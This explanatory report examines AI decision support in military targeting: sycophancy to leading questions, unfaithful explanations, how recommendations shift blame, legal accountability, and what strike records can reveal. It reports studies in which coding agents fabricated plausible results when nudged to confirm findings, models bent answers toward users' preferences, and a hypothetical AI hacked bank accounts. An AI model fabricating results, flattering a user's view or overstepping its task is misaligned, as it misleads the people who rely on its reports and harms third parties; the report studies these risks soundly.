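An explanation is unfaithful if the reasons it states are not what produced the answer. A model might call a site a command post "because of the antennas on the roof" when it actually gave that answer because the question contained the word "confirm". A lawyer who checked the roof would find the antennas, but that wouldn't show whether they affected the answer. To test that, someone would have to remove the antennas from the file, or "confirm" from the question, and see whether the answer changes.

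*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns commanders that language models can fabricate justifications, that these tend to match what the user expects, and that such explanations can make people accept more wrong recommendations. Three of the paper's four authors work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The warning relies on two studies from 2023, so it concerns models that are now several generations old.

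*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether two newer systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could rerun the analyses behind published papers. When the prompts were changed to encourage the agents to confirm the published results, average accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. But where both agents had originally judged, correctly, that an analysis could not be completed, the new prompts led them to make up plausible results, partly by taking numbers from the paper itself.

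Accuracy may have held up because most of the published results were right, so pushing the model towards them usually pushed it towards the correct answer. The same could happen in a headquarters with good analysts. If staff reveal their view in every question, the model will look accurate on average, but it will be least useful in the few cases where the staff are wrong.

### One target file, two questions

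Suppose a target file describes a building with a rooftop antenna, vehicles arriving at night, one intercepted call by a suspected officer, and children going in and out during the day. An analyst asks a model, "What is this site most likely to be, and what is the evidence for and against?" The model answers that it is probably an apartment block where one resident may be a fighter. Another analyst gives the model the same file and writes, "Confirm that this site is a command post." This time the model lists the antenna, the vehicles and the call, and leaves the children for the last line, although every sentence in both answers could be true.

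The file is the same, so the difference must come from the wording or from chance. Asking each question ten times in fresh conversations would help to separate the two. *SyPS* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to such wording, also includes a version in which the user mentions that other people may disagree. Here the user could write, "Some analysts think this is an apartment block."

Even a consistent difference would not prove sycophancy. The model may have treated "confirm" as a request for supporting evidence, which is legitimate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes calling an answer sycophantic only when the user gives a cue, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer worse. Checking the last condition requires knowing what the building really was.

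A headquarters could do this with old files. As an invented example, suppose it has 100 files on buildings it has since identified for certain, 50 on command posts and 50 on ordinary buildings, and the model gives these results.

| | Neutral question | "Confirm that this site is a command post" |
|---|---|---|
| Command posts identified as command posts | 40 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Ordinary buildings identified as command posts | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
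| Correct answers | 85 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Chance that the building is a command post if the model says it is | 89% | 61% |

A commander who wants to be 85% sure before a strike could act on a "yes" to the neutral question but not on a "yes" to the leading one. Someone who sees only the answer in the strike file cannot tell which question was asked. But a "no" to the leading question deserves more attention than a "no" to the neutral one, because in this example only 3 of the 23 buildings that got a "no" to the leading question were command posts, compared with 10 of 55 for the neutral question.

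The comparison would measure how much a question's wording changes the model's answer, but not whether the commander had already decided. A leading question suggests somebody had a preferred answer, though it may only reflect how that analyst writes.

### Questions with no answer to check

Many of the questions officers might ask a language model will never have a known right answer. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College article, Pfaff (2026) argues that the usual standard for trusting military AI, accuracy in tests, works for classifiers but not for systems that write plans or predict what the enemy will do. If a classifier labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle check, and engineers can retrain the software if it was wrong. A plan is harder to judge, because one that failed may still have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have rested on bad reasoning.

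Pfaff would instead judge whether the people and software together suit their environment. This includes whether they present information clearly, produce plausible explanations and revise their view when events contradict it. Checking for revision would help against sycophancy, but checking for plausibility would not help much, since a sycophantic model can argue plausibly for either side.

Targeting involves both kinds of question. Whether a building is a command post has a right answer, so accuracy tests still apply. Pfaff has in mind questions like whether destroying it would make the enemy retreat. An army can still test whether a model's forecast depends on what the commander wants. Parikh's choices between coffee and tea had no right answer either, but the effect of stating a preference was measurable. If, on the same evidence, a model predicts a retreat for a commander who favours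 the strike and a counterattack for one who opposes it, neither forecast should carry much weight.

### What is known about military use

Language models reached US targeting staffs largely through Maven. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field, had licences for the Maven Smart System by early 2026. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that classification limits what they know about current systems. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon dropped the company over a dispute about contract terms. Planners were still using Anthropic's products in March 2026, including in the Middle East, according to Washington Technology. An Anthropic official said the company had not validated that its model could reliably compile target lists. Anthropic's staff learned only afterwards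 that the military had used the company's tools to plan the January raid into Venezuela.

In September, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief said in October that the change had not affected operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both. User preference is a poor measure of sycophancy, since *A Rational Analysis* cites experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

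Using several models could reduce errors or increase them, depending on how staff combine the answers. Suppose each of three models wrongly identifies an ordinary building as a command post 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If staff require all three to agree, the error rate falls below 1%. If they ask the models one at a time and accept the first "yes", it rises to 49%. Real models tend to share some mistakes, so both figures would move towards 20%.

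One US official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. The rule is partly meant to make them learn the tools, and it could catch errors. But if staff run a finished assessment through the model, they will give it their conclusion before it produces its own.

Much less is known about what officers actually ask, whether their questions reveal a preference, and how the military's versions of these models respond. No public study appears to have tested sycophancy in targeting, so the best estimates of the effect come from tests using trivia questions and choices of hot drink. The researcher Jonathan Kwik discusses the danger in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), an article he describes as an initial perspective. He proposes better design and training for militaries, including the Dutch army, which is developing a chatbot called DefGPT, according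 to the Asser Institute, where he works. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how often public models choose civilian and dual-use targets in simulated conflicts. Researchers could use the same measures to look for sycophancy by comparing runs with and without a commander's stated preference.

### A model told to object

A commander can also tell a model to argue against the plan. Probasco and colleagues list such criticism, of both intelligence findings and plans, among the proposed military uses of AI. They also describe REASON, a US intelligence research programme for software to challenge analysts' conclusions. A model can raise objections quickly and without risking a career. In Anbar, where plans reached headquarters too late for proper review, it could have listed objections before the helicopters left.

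A model told to object to a plan will usually produce objections even when the plan is good. If every plan gets ten objections, a busy staff can't tell from their presence which plans are bad, and will soon stop reading them. An objection is more useful if someone can check it. "The intelligence may be outdated" applies to almost any target, whereas "this image shows a sports field that the database entry doesn't mention" might have saved the school in Minab.

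It is less certain whether such objections change minds. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues took account of an AI that contradicted them, but that AI was giving its own estimate, and people may discount an adviser they know was told to disagree. The pathologists also had no plan to defend, whereas a commander who has already assigned the aircraft can ask the same model to rebut its own objections, which it will probably also do well.

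## Does a recommendation spread or shift the blame?

A commander who uses a language model to write the case for a strike can show that document to an investigator if the strike goes wrong. Critics often say that this protection is the real purpose of AI advice. Their accusation combines three claims: that people choose differently when advice makes a choice easier to defend, that observers blame a person less for following advice, and that courts end up holding nobody responsible. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an officer might approve a strike because he expects the software's recommendation to protect him, but everyone might blame him anyway.

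### Recommendations that make a mistake cheaper

The best evidence that advice changes decisions by making them easier to defend comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. From March 2011, court staff used a checklist that gave each arrested person up to 24 points for things like missed court dates, and they could tell the judge by phone whether the person's risk was low, moderate or high. That June, a new state law added a recommendation not to demand money bail from anyone rated low or moderate risk, while the scoring stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction in about 131,000 cases.

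A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a visible mistake. A judge who jails someone who would have behaved well has made a mistake that nobody can see. In Albright's model, the judge therefore compares the cost of detaining someone with this:

expected cost of release = P(misconduct) × cost to the judge of a visible mistake

As an invented example, suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released. The judge would face 100 units of criticism if that happened, and 15 for detaining the defendant. Release therefore carries 20 units of expected criticism, more than detention, so the judge requires money bail. If the judge can point to an official recommendation to release, misconduct might bring only 60 units. The expected criticism for release falls to 12 and the judge releases the defendant, although nothing about the defendant has changed.

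After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk people who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to high-risk people, for whom there was no recommendation. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had ignored the ratings before the law required judges to consider them. Albright therefore compared people just below and just above the 14-point line for high risk, and estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. Based on that estimate, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions near the line by 4.6 to 6.2 points, from 16%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and judges hardly needed a rating to know that these people were low-risk.

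This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Albright did not measure what judges feared or whether anyone criticised them. The law required judges who rejected the recommendation to give a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Judges may have wanted to avoid even that small effort, or felt they ought to follow the legislature.

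If the recommendation encouraged lenient choices by shifting blame, the blame probably moved to politicians rather than to the checklist. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature that set the recommendation. An order to accept the software's listings might therefore protect officers in a strike cell more than the score itself would.

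A recommendation can also make it riskier for an officer to disagree. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who is reluctant to overrule a cautious recommendation because a mistake would then be worse for them. In targeting, the cautious choice for an officer's career depends on which mistakes superiors notice. An officer who removes a man from the list will have to explain that decision if the man later kills soldiers, but if the officer leaves a shopkeeper on the list and he dies in the strike, perhaps nobody will find out about the mistake. An officer who doubts the software may therefore still approve what it recommends.

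### Do observers blame people less?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people can escape punishment by handing a task to a machine. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles, and each then chose whether to use their own answers or a delegate's to determine another participant's pay. Some could delegate to a person, and others to an algorithm that performed as well as the people in the room. The affected participant could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (€4). The table shows the average adjustment when the answer was wrong, though participants were fairly generous even in those cases.

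| Available delegate | Decision-maker used own answer | Decision-maker delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 |

The machine's failure cost the decision-maker about 44 cents less than the decision-maker's own failure, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The difference for human delegates could easily have been chance. But Feier and colleagues tested each row separately, and showing that machines give better cover than people requires comparing the rows. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that a gap this large between the two differences would arise by chance about one time in five. Participants also did not delegate significantly more often to the machine (56%) than to a person (46%), so there is little sign that they expected it to protect them.

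Delegation also differs from advice, because an officer who receives a recommendation still has to approve it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) studied advice. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice.

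| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from AI | 6.03 |

Bad advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether a person or an AI gave it. Evaluators held selfish decision-makers more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but did not punish them more. On this evidence, a sympathetic colleague's advice could protect a commander from punishment as well as an AI's could. The commander would also have a reason to avoid advice that might oppose the decision, since people who ignored good advice received about 13% more punishment than those who got no advice.

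The decision-makers in this experiment could not influence the advice. A commander, however, may have lowered the threshold or reworded the question until the software produced the desired recommendation, and observers who knew this might be much less forgiving.

Observers can blame an AI heavily when it chooses the harmful act itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. This user had asked for something harmless and approved nothing, so people might blame an officer who approves a named target more. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) used a military case, a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. It compared a human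 drone pilot with an AI and an autonomous drone, so it also didn't test how people judge an officer who approves a machine's proposal.

People may also use a machine to excuse their conduct to themselves. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), over 80% of people cheated when they could set a goal for a machine, and fewer did when they had to give it explicit rules, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. Leib and colleagues suggest that a vague goal leaves room for an excuse. A commander who demands 100 targets a day may find it easier to ignore how staff meet the quota than one who has to write down that changing phones counts as evidence. In the same research, machines also carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than people did, according to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026).

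### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues that automation can increase the blame on the person nearest to the machine. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, an operator absorbs the blame for a failure largely outside their control, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites Elish's work on aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility stayed "focused on the figure of the pilot".

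This account and that of Feier and colleagues concern people in different positions, so they don't necessarily conflict. The participants who escaped some punishment had chosen to use the machine, while Elish's pilots had to supervise one that others had designed and bought. In an army, the commander who adopts the software is more like the participants, and the night-shift officer who approves its listings is more like the pilots. The same recommendation could reduce the commander's blame and increase the officer's. No experiment described here has tested both effects in one case, and aviation accidents are only a rough guide to military investigations because the armed forces usually judge their own staff.

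Officers can take the blame for a decision that hardly felt like theirs. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. An AI left them all six possible actions, or only four, two or one, and every option in the last emergency led to a crash. People with only one option felt clearly less responsible for the crash, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one option could reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

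An officer who can only approve or reject a single proposed target is in much the same position. Adding an obviously bad second target might restore the officer's sense of responsibility without improving the decision. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

### What a court would have to show

As of 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting, according to Bo. Predictions about how courts would treat such a case therefore rest on general law.

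A prosecutor would have to show that the accused carried out the prohibited attack, or contributed to it in a way the law recognises, and had the required state of mind, which is the main obstacle. Bo writes that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent, so an officer who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks has not committed the crime of attacking civilians. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Bo is answering, argues that the same is true of a soldier without AI, and that AI matters only if it widens the accountability gap.

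Suppose a commander approves strikes on 1,000 listed people, knowing that about 100 are civilians but not which ones. Under a strict test of intent, the defence could argue that the commander never aimed at a civilian. Bo expects courts to move towards asking what risks the accused knew about or could have foreseen. Under that test, a measured error rate would help the prosecution, because the commander would find it harder to plead ignorance than if the names had come from an informant whose accuracy nobody had checked.

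Bo also expects more cases to concern failures to supervise, since supervision is often the main task left to the human. The doctrine of command responsibility already allows a court to convict a military commander for crimes by troops under the commander's effective control, if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. Software is not a subordinate, and an officer who made an honest mistake may not have committed a crime. A prosecutor might do better to charge the commander directly for ordering the attacks or setting the rule behind them, but would still have to prove the commander's own state of mind.

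The duty to take precautions applies more widely because it does not depend on intent. Villar explains that people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The duty is the same whether the commander chose the building a week ago or first saw it on the software's list. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, but for planned strikes on fixed buildings the army chose the pace, so it has a fairly weak argument that it could not check thousands of targets in a day. A breach of this duty does not by itself make anyone a war criminal.

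Accidental harm to civilians can therefore leave no individual guilty. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) accepts the high bar for criminal guilt but calls the result a loophole, because victims have no guaranteed right to compensation either. Crootof has long proposed a separate system to compensate them. The loophole is older than AI targeting. The United States called its 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident". The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe strikes after which "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". The planner blames the commander for demanding a low casualty estimate, and the commander blames the estimate. AI adds programmers, data labellers and vendors to the people involved, which could make the problem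 worse, but no court cases yet show by how much.

### AI as an alibi

Some critics think a large part of AI's value to an army is the lack of accountability. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that targeting software in Gaza gave Israel "an alibi for the prosecution of wholesale methods of killing". On this account, people who wanted to bomb a target can excuse themselves because the software makes it look like the product of a calculation. The army can also deny that a machine decided, because a human approved the target. Downey calls this human safeguard a "convenient fallacy".

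The public record better supports the second alibi. The IDF and Hegseth have both answered criticism by saying that people make the decisions, but no published testimony from Gaza describes an officer using a score to excuse a strike that the score had not caused. Downey could reply that software can excuse people without anyone planning it or saying so. That is possible, but the lack of prosecutions is poor evidence for it, because prosecutions for mistaken strikes were already rare before armies used this software.

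Crootof blames the institution instead. She argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was flawed, and that asking whether AI was part of it distracts from that. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people under its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, and Hegseth later eliminated the positions. Crootof also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

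Crootof and Downey agree that the people who set up the system are responsible for what it does, but disagree about whether those people could make it safe. Crootof thinks the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the commitment. Downey argues that developers never designed this kind of AI to allow more than routine oversight. If so, restoring the 166 posts would not be enough. The strike on the school in Minab cannot settle this disagreement, because outsiders do not know whether the missing staff would have reviewed that building. The strike does count against explanations that blame software alone, because an analyst's 2019 warning about the building reportedly never reached the target database.

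### Who blamed whom after Minab

People have given at least five explanations in the public argument about Minab. The interests in the last column of the table are inferred, and are not necessarily why anyone spoke.

| What went wrong | Who said so | Who would benefit if people accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on Palantir's software | September news reports on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry | Planners, commanders and the keepers of the old database |
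| Outdated data from the DIA | Anonymous officials in March | CENTCOM and Palantir |
| Errors by staff who compile target lists and read satellite images | Albergotti's sources | Palantir and the commanders who adopted Maven |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Cohen's sources | Intelligence staff, whose databases contained the warnings |
| A flawed targeting process and cuts to civilian harm work | Crootof | Hegseth's critics and supporters of the closed programmes |

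President Trump blamed Iran. Some people also speculated about Anthropic's Claude, which Crootof attributes to the strike coming days after Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon. Crootof points out that US military contractors are protected from paying for the harm their defective products cause, so the main risk to a company like Palantir is probably losing future contracts.

An explanation can be true even if it benefits the person giving it. Knowing a source's motives would help most if the source blamed their own office, since they would have little reason to invent the story. But most of the sources on Minab are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether an official who blamed the DIA worked for CENTCOM or for the DIA itself.

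The explanations also don't compete as much as the table suggests. Leib and colleagues asked evaluators to divide responsibility on a single scale, so any share they gave to the adviser reduced the decision-maker's. Responsibility for a strike need not work this way. The DIA could have prevented the attack by updating the entry, and commanders might have prevented it by acting on the warnings, but neither failure makes the other smaller. An inquiry that lists software as one of several causes therefore doesn't excuse the commanders, even if a headline gives that impression.

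### Blame does not show which came first

When everyone quickly blames the software after a strike, that is weak evidence that the commander had already decided to attack, though people who suspect this often cite it. For example, one commander might bomb a school after wanting to hit it for a week before the software listed it, while another might bomb a school they had never heard of, having approved the listing without reading the file. Both would have the same reason to tell an investigator that the system identified a military target, and their statements could be identical.

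A commander who blames the software may even be giving slight evidence against the idea that the choice came first. The excuse is true if the commander deferred to the software, and people probably offer true excuses more readily than false ones. A commander who chose first may never mention the software, because the order is on record or because the commander is proud of it. A recommendation can therefore ratify an earlier decision without anyone trying to spread the blame.

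A recommendation can also cause a strike by protecting the commander from blame, if the commander wants to hit a building but will not risk it without that protection. The commander may want the recommendation only to show an investigator, but it still strongly influences the decision. Similarly, the recommendation in Kentucky appears to have changed judges' decisions without telling them much about the defendants.

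An official who says the software caused the Minab strike is claiming that Maven strongly influenced it. If that is true, nobody was simply using Maven to ratify a choice already made. An official who makes the claim falsely may be hiding an earlier decision to hit the building, or only a failure to check an old database entry.

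## What can investigators learn from records after a strike?

What people say after a strike is a poor guide to whether a recommendation changed the decision. Records that staff made before anyone knew the strike would go wrong are better evidence. An investigator can collect these records without changing how a headquarters works. Many probably already exist in the targeting software, the weapons store, the lawyers' files and the minutes of meetings.

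### One strike file in order of time

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters bombs building 14 at 2 p.m. and kills a family. An investigator compiles these entries from several computer systems.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:40 | Staff reserve an aircraft and two bombs for building 14 |
| 11:05 | An analyst asks the software for links between building 14 and the enemy, and it finds none |
| 11:20 | The analyst repeats the search over a longer period |
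| 11:22 | The software recommends building 14 as a target |
| 11:31 | A military lawyer opens the file |
| 11:34 | The lawyer clears the strike |
| 11:36 | The commander approves it |

Staff reserved the bombs almost three hours before the software recommended building 14, so the recommendation cannot have prompted the reservation. The analyst also repeated the search until the software recommended the building. Both facts suggest that somebody had already decided to strike it and that the recommendation served to justify that decision.

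Staff may reserve bombs before the evidence arrives as contingency planning, because arming an aircraft takes time. A careful headquarters might reserve bombs each morning for every building it may want to strike, and release them if the evidence does not arrive. The log of reservations for other buildings can help investigators judge whether this happened. If staff reserved bombs for 12 buildings that morning and released nine of the reservations after finding nothing, investigators can learn little from the entry for building 14 about what the commander wanted. If building 14 was the only one, and the headquarters had not released a reservation for lack of evidence in months, it is much more likely that the AI recommendation was used to justify a decision already made.

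The investigator should also check what each recorded time means. Suppose the weapons store uses Greenwich time and the other systems use local time, which is three hours ahead. A bomb reservation logged at 08:40 was then made at 11:40 local time, four minutes after the commander approved the strike, and the sequence is no longer suspicious. A recorded time may also be when somebody typed the entry, which can be hours after the event.

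Even if the clocks agree and the commander chose first, this shows only that the recommendation had little influence. The staff might have spent the previous day checking building 14 properly, which would make this a case of independent agreement. The lawyer's three-minute review looks hasty, but three minutes might be enough for a lawyer who had read most of the file the night before. The access log should show that earlier visit, unless the lawyer read a printed copy.

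### What the other records can show

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier target lists | Somebody named the target before the software did | A list of possible targets is not a decision to strike them |
| Searches and repeated runs | Staff put the building's name in the question, or searched until it appeared | A second search may correct a mistake in the first |
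| Versions of thresholds and weights | The target qualified only after somebody changed the settings | New evidence may have justified the change |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Officers reject some recommendations, and on what grounds | They may reject only the targets they never wanted |
| Time spent on each file | The officer had too little time to read the evidence | The officer may have read it elsewhere, or left the file open over lunch |
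| Rejected and undisplayed options | The commander never saw a plausible alternative | The software may not save what it filters out |

The log of searches could help investigators learn what AI contributed to targeting in the war with Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 96 hours. "Generated" could mean that Grok found buildings nobody had considered, or that it wrote up entries from an old list. If staff asked about a whole district, that would suggest Grok found the buildings, but if they named a building, they probably already had it in mind.

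An investigator may also want to rerun a recommendation with the old settings to see whether the target still appears. This is fairly easy with a fixed scoring formula if someone saved the earlier version and the data. It is harder with a language model that the army has since replaced, as the Pentagon did with Claude in 2026. Saving each answer with its question and the model version would at least preserve what the staff saw.

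Investigators can learn from the date someone last checked a target, even without any records from the AI. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said the agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. According to the analyst, staff routinely warned their superiors that entries had gone years without review, and the leadership considered this acceptable. This is one person's allegation, but investigators could easily check it against the database. If the school in Minab counted as a developed target and was last validated before February 2021, staff had broken the rule before Maven displayed anything.

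### Cases just above and just below a threshold

A single file rarely shows whether a recommendation influenced a decision, so an investigator would also look for patterns across many files. Suppose software lists everyone with a score of 80 or more. People who score 81 are hardly more suspicious than people who score 79, so the evidence about the two groups should be similar on average. If strikes become much more common at exactly 80, being on the list is probably the cause. Albright used the same idea to study Kentucky's bail recommendations. The table compares two invented headquarters.

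| | Strikes on people scoring 78 or 79 | Strikes on people scoring 80 or 81 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters A | 12 of 400 (3%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 37 points |
| Headquarters B | 152 of 400 (38%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 2 points |

The listing has a large influence on borderline cases at headquarters A, while something else seems to determine whom the staff strike at headquarters B. But even with 400 people on each side of the line, chance could hide a real jump in the strike rate of up to about nine percentage points. Investigators also have to count people below the line whose files never reached an officer, because otherwise they would have nobody to compare with the people on the list.

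The comparison is unreliable if staff can choose who falls on which side of the line. Suppose the commander wants to target a man who scores 78, and an analyst adds a doubtful phone link that raises his score to 80. The people just above the line would then include those the commander already wanted to target, and the jump would reflect the commander's preference. If 600 people scored 80 and only 200 scored 79, the investigator should suspect that staff adjusted scores in this way. Another rule that changes at the same score could also produce the jump by itself, for example if the headquarters accepts more civilian deaths for anyone who scores 80 or above.

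The score may still matter even without a jump at 80. Officers who can see everyone's score might treat 79 and 81 alike but take both far more seriously than 40. Strikes would then increase gradually with the score. The comparison also covers only borderline cases, and the commander may have chosen the people who score 99 long before.

A jump in strikes at the cutoff score would not show whether officers checked the evidence, or why the cutoff was 80. If the headquarters keeps old versions of its settings, the investigator can compare strikes before and after the cutoff changed. For example, after it was lowered from 80 to 78, strikes on people scoring 78 or 79 might rise while strikes on those scoring 85 stay the same. That would suggest that listing people caused the rise. If strikes on both groups rose together, it would be more likely that superiors had asked for more strikes that day.

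### Targets the commander had already listed

The other comparison uses a list the commander made before the software ran. An investigator would sort every target the staff considered by whether it was on that list and whether the software recommended it. Here is an invented example.

| | Software recommended it | Software did not recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| On the commander's earlier list | 285 of 300 struck (95%) | 90 of 100 struck (90%) |
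| Not on the list | 420 of 700 struck (60%) | 4 of 200 struck (2%) |

Among the targets the software recommended, the commander was much more likely to approve those already on the commander's list. Comparing them with targets the software did not recommend helps show how much its recommendations mattered. A recommendation raised the strike rate by only five percentage points for targets on the list, compared with 58 points for targets not on the list. This commander seems to have acted on a prior choice in some cases and relied on the software in others.

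Better evidence could also explain the gap between 95% and 60%, since staff may have worked for weeks on the targets the commander had listed. To check this, the investigator could ask reviewers to grade the evidence for each target without telling them which ones were on the list, then compare targets with similar grades. Targets with weak evidence would be the most revealing. If the commander approved 18 of 20 such targets from the list and 6 of 20 from elsewhere, stronger evidence could not explain the difference.

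The former analyst said that the US database held hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, of which staff had fully developed only a small fraction. A building's presence in that database is therefore almost no evidence of what a commander wanted. Investigators need a dated list of the targets the commander asked to strike, in a form that nobody could edit later. The software must also not have used that list as an input, or its recommendations would partly repeat the commander's choices. A commander who gives such instructions only by telephone will leave no list, so similar approval rates do not rule out an earlier preference.

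### Who has to keep the records?

The main US rule on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. The directive therefore does not require anyone to record why Maven listed a building, though other military rules, some of them classified, may.

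In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. The deadline passed in early September and no new text appears to be public, so outsiders can still consult only the 2023 version.

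The memorandum also ordered a classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. It does not itself require logs of targeting recommendations. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That should leave a record when a supplier changes the software, but the memorandum has no similar rule for a commander who changes a threshold.

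The US House draft of the 2027 defence act would extend the Pentagon's rules to decision-support systems. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". The Senate committee's draft, which is more specific about records, would require systems to keep their target selection data and logic and would set up a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's was still a committee text, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

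A separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, comes closest to requiring the records an investigator would need. Its design rules apply to autonomous weapons and to other military AI, "to the maximum extent practicable". Systems would have to record "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" well enough for a review after the strike. In the invented case, this would probably preserve records of the search at 11:05 and the approval at 11:36. It might not preserve the record of the bomb reservation, which staff made in a different system, or the minutes of a meeting about building 14.

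Kelly's bill would also create a repository of incidents, including those in which a system selects targets "inconsistent with commander intent or rules of engagement". Staff would have to report a system whose selections conflicted with the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. If the system's selection matched a commander's bad choice, they would not have to report it on that ground unless the choice also broke the rules of engagement. The repository could therefore collect many conflicts between systems and commanders but omit most cases in which a system's recommendation supported a decision the commander had already made.

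Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems and requiring logs, readable traces of the AI's reasoning, and a named person accountable for each engagement. The logs would help investigators most because they would record what the officer asked the system. The traces are weaker evidence, since a language model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Naming one person would let investigators know whom to interview, but it could also determine in advance who is blamed for a choice that somebody more senior made.

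The 2026 defence act, which is already law, deals mainly with other stages. LawAI, a research group on AI law, lists a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's important provisions. Assessing a model could give investigators an error rate to compare with the approval rate, but it would not show what happened before a particular strike.

Australia's defence department published a policy on AI in March 2026. It requires uses of AI to be lawful, follow a set of values and have controls proportionate to the risk. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls this the right policy but says it does not yet define the standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation. In the article's hypothetical case, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has recommended.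 The officer has never met the allied analysts who spent 16 hours studying the target.

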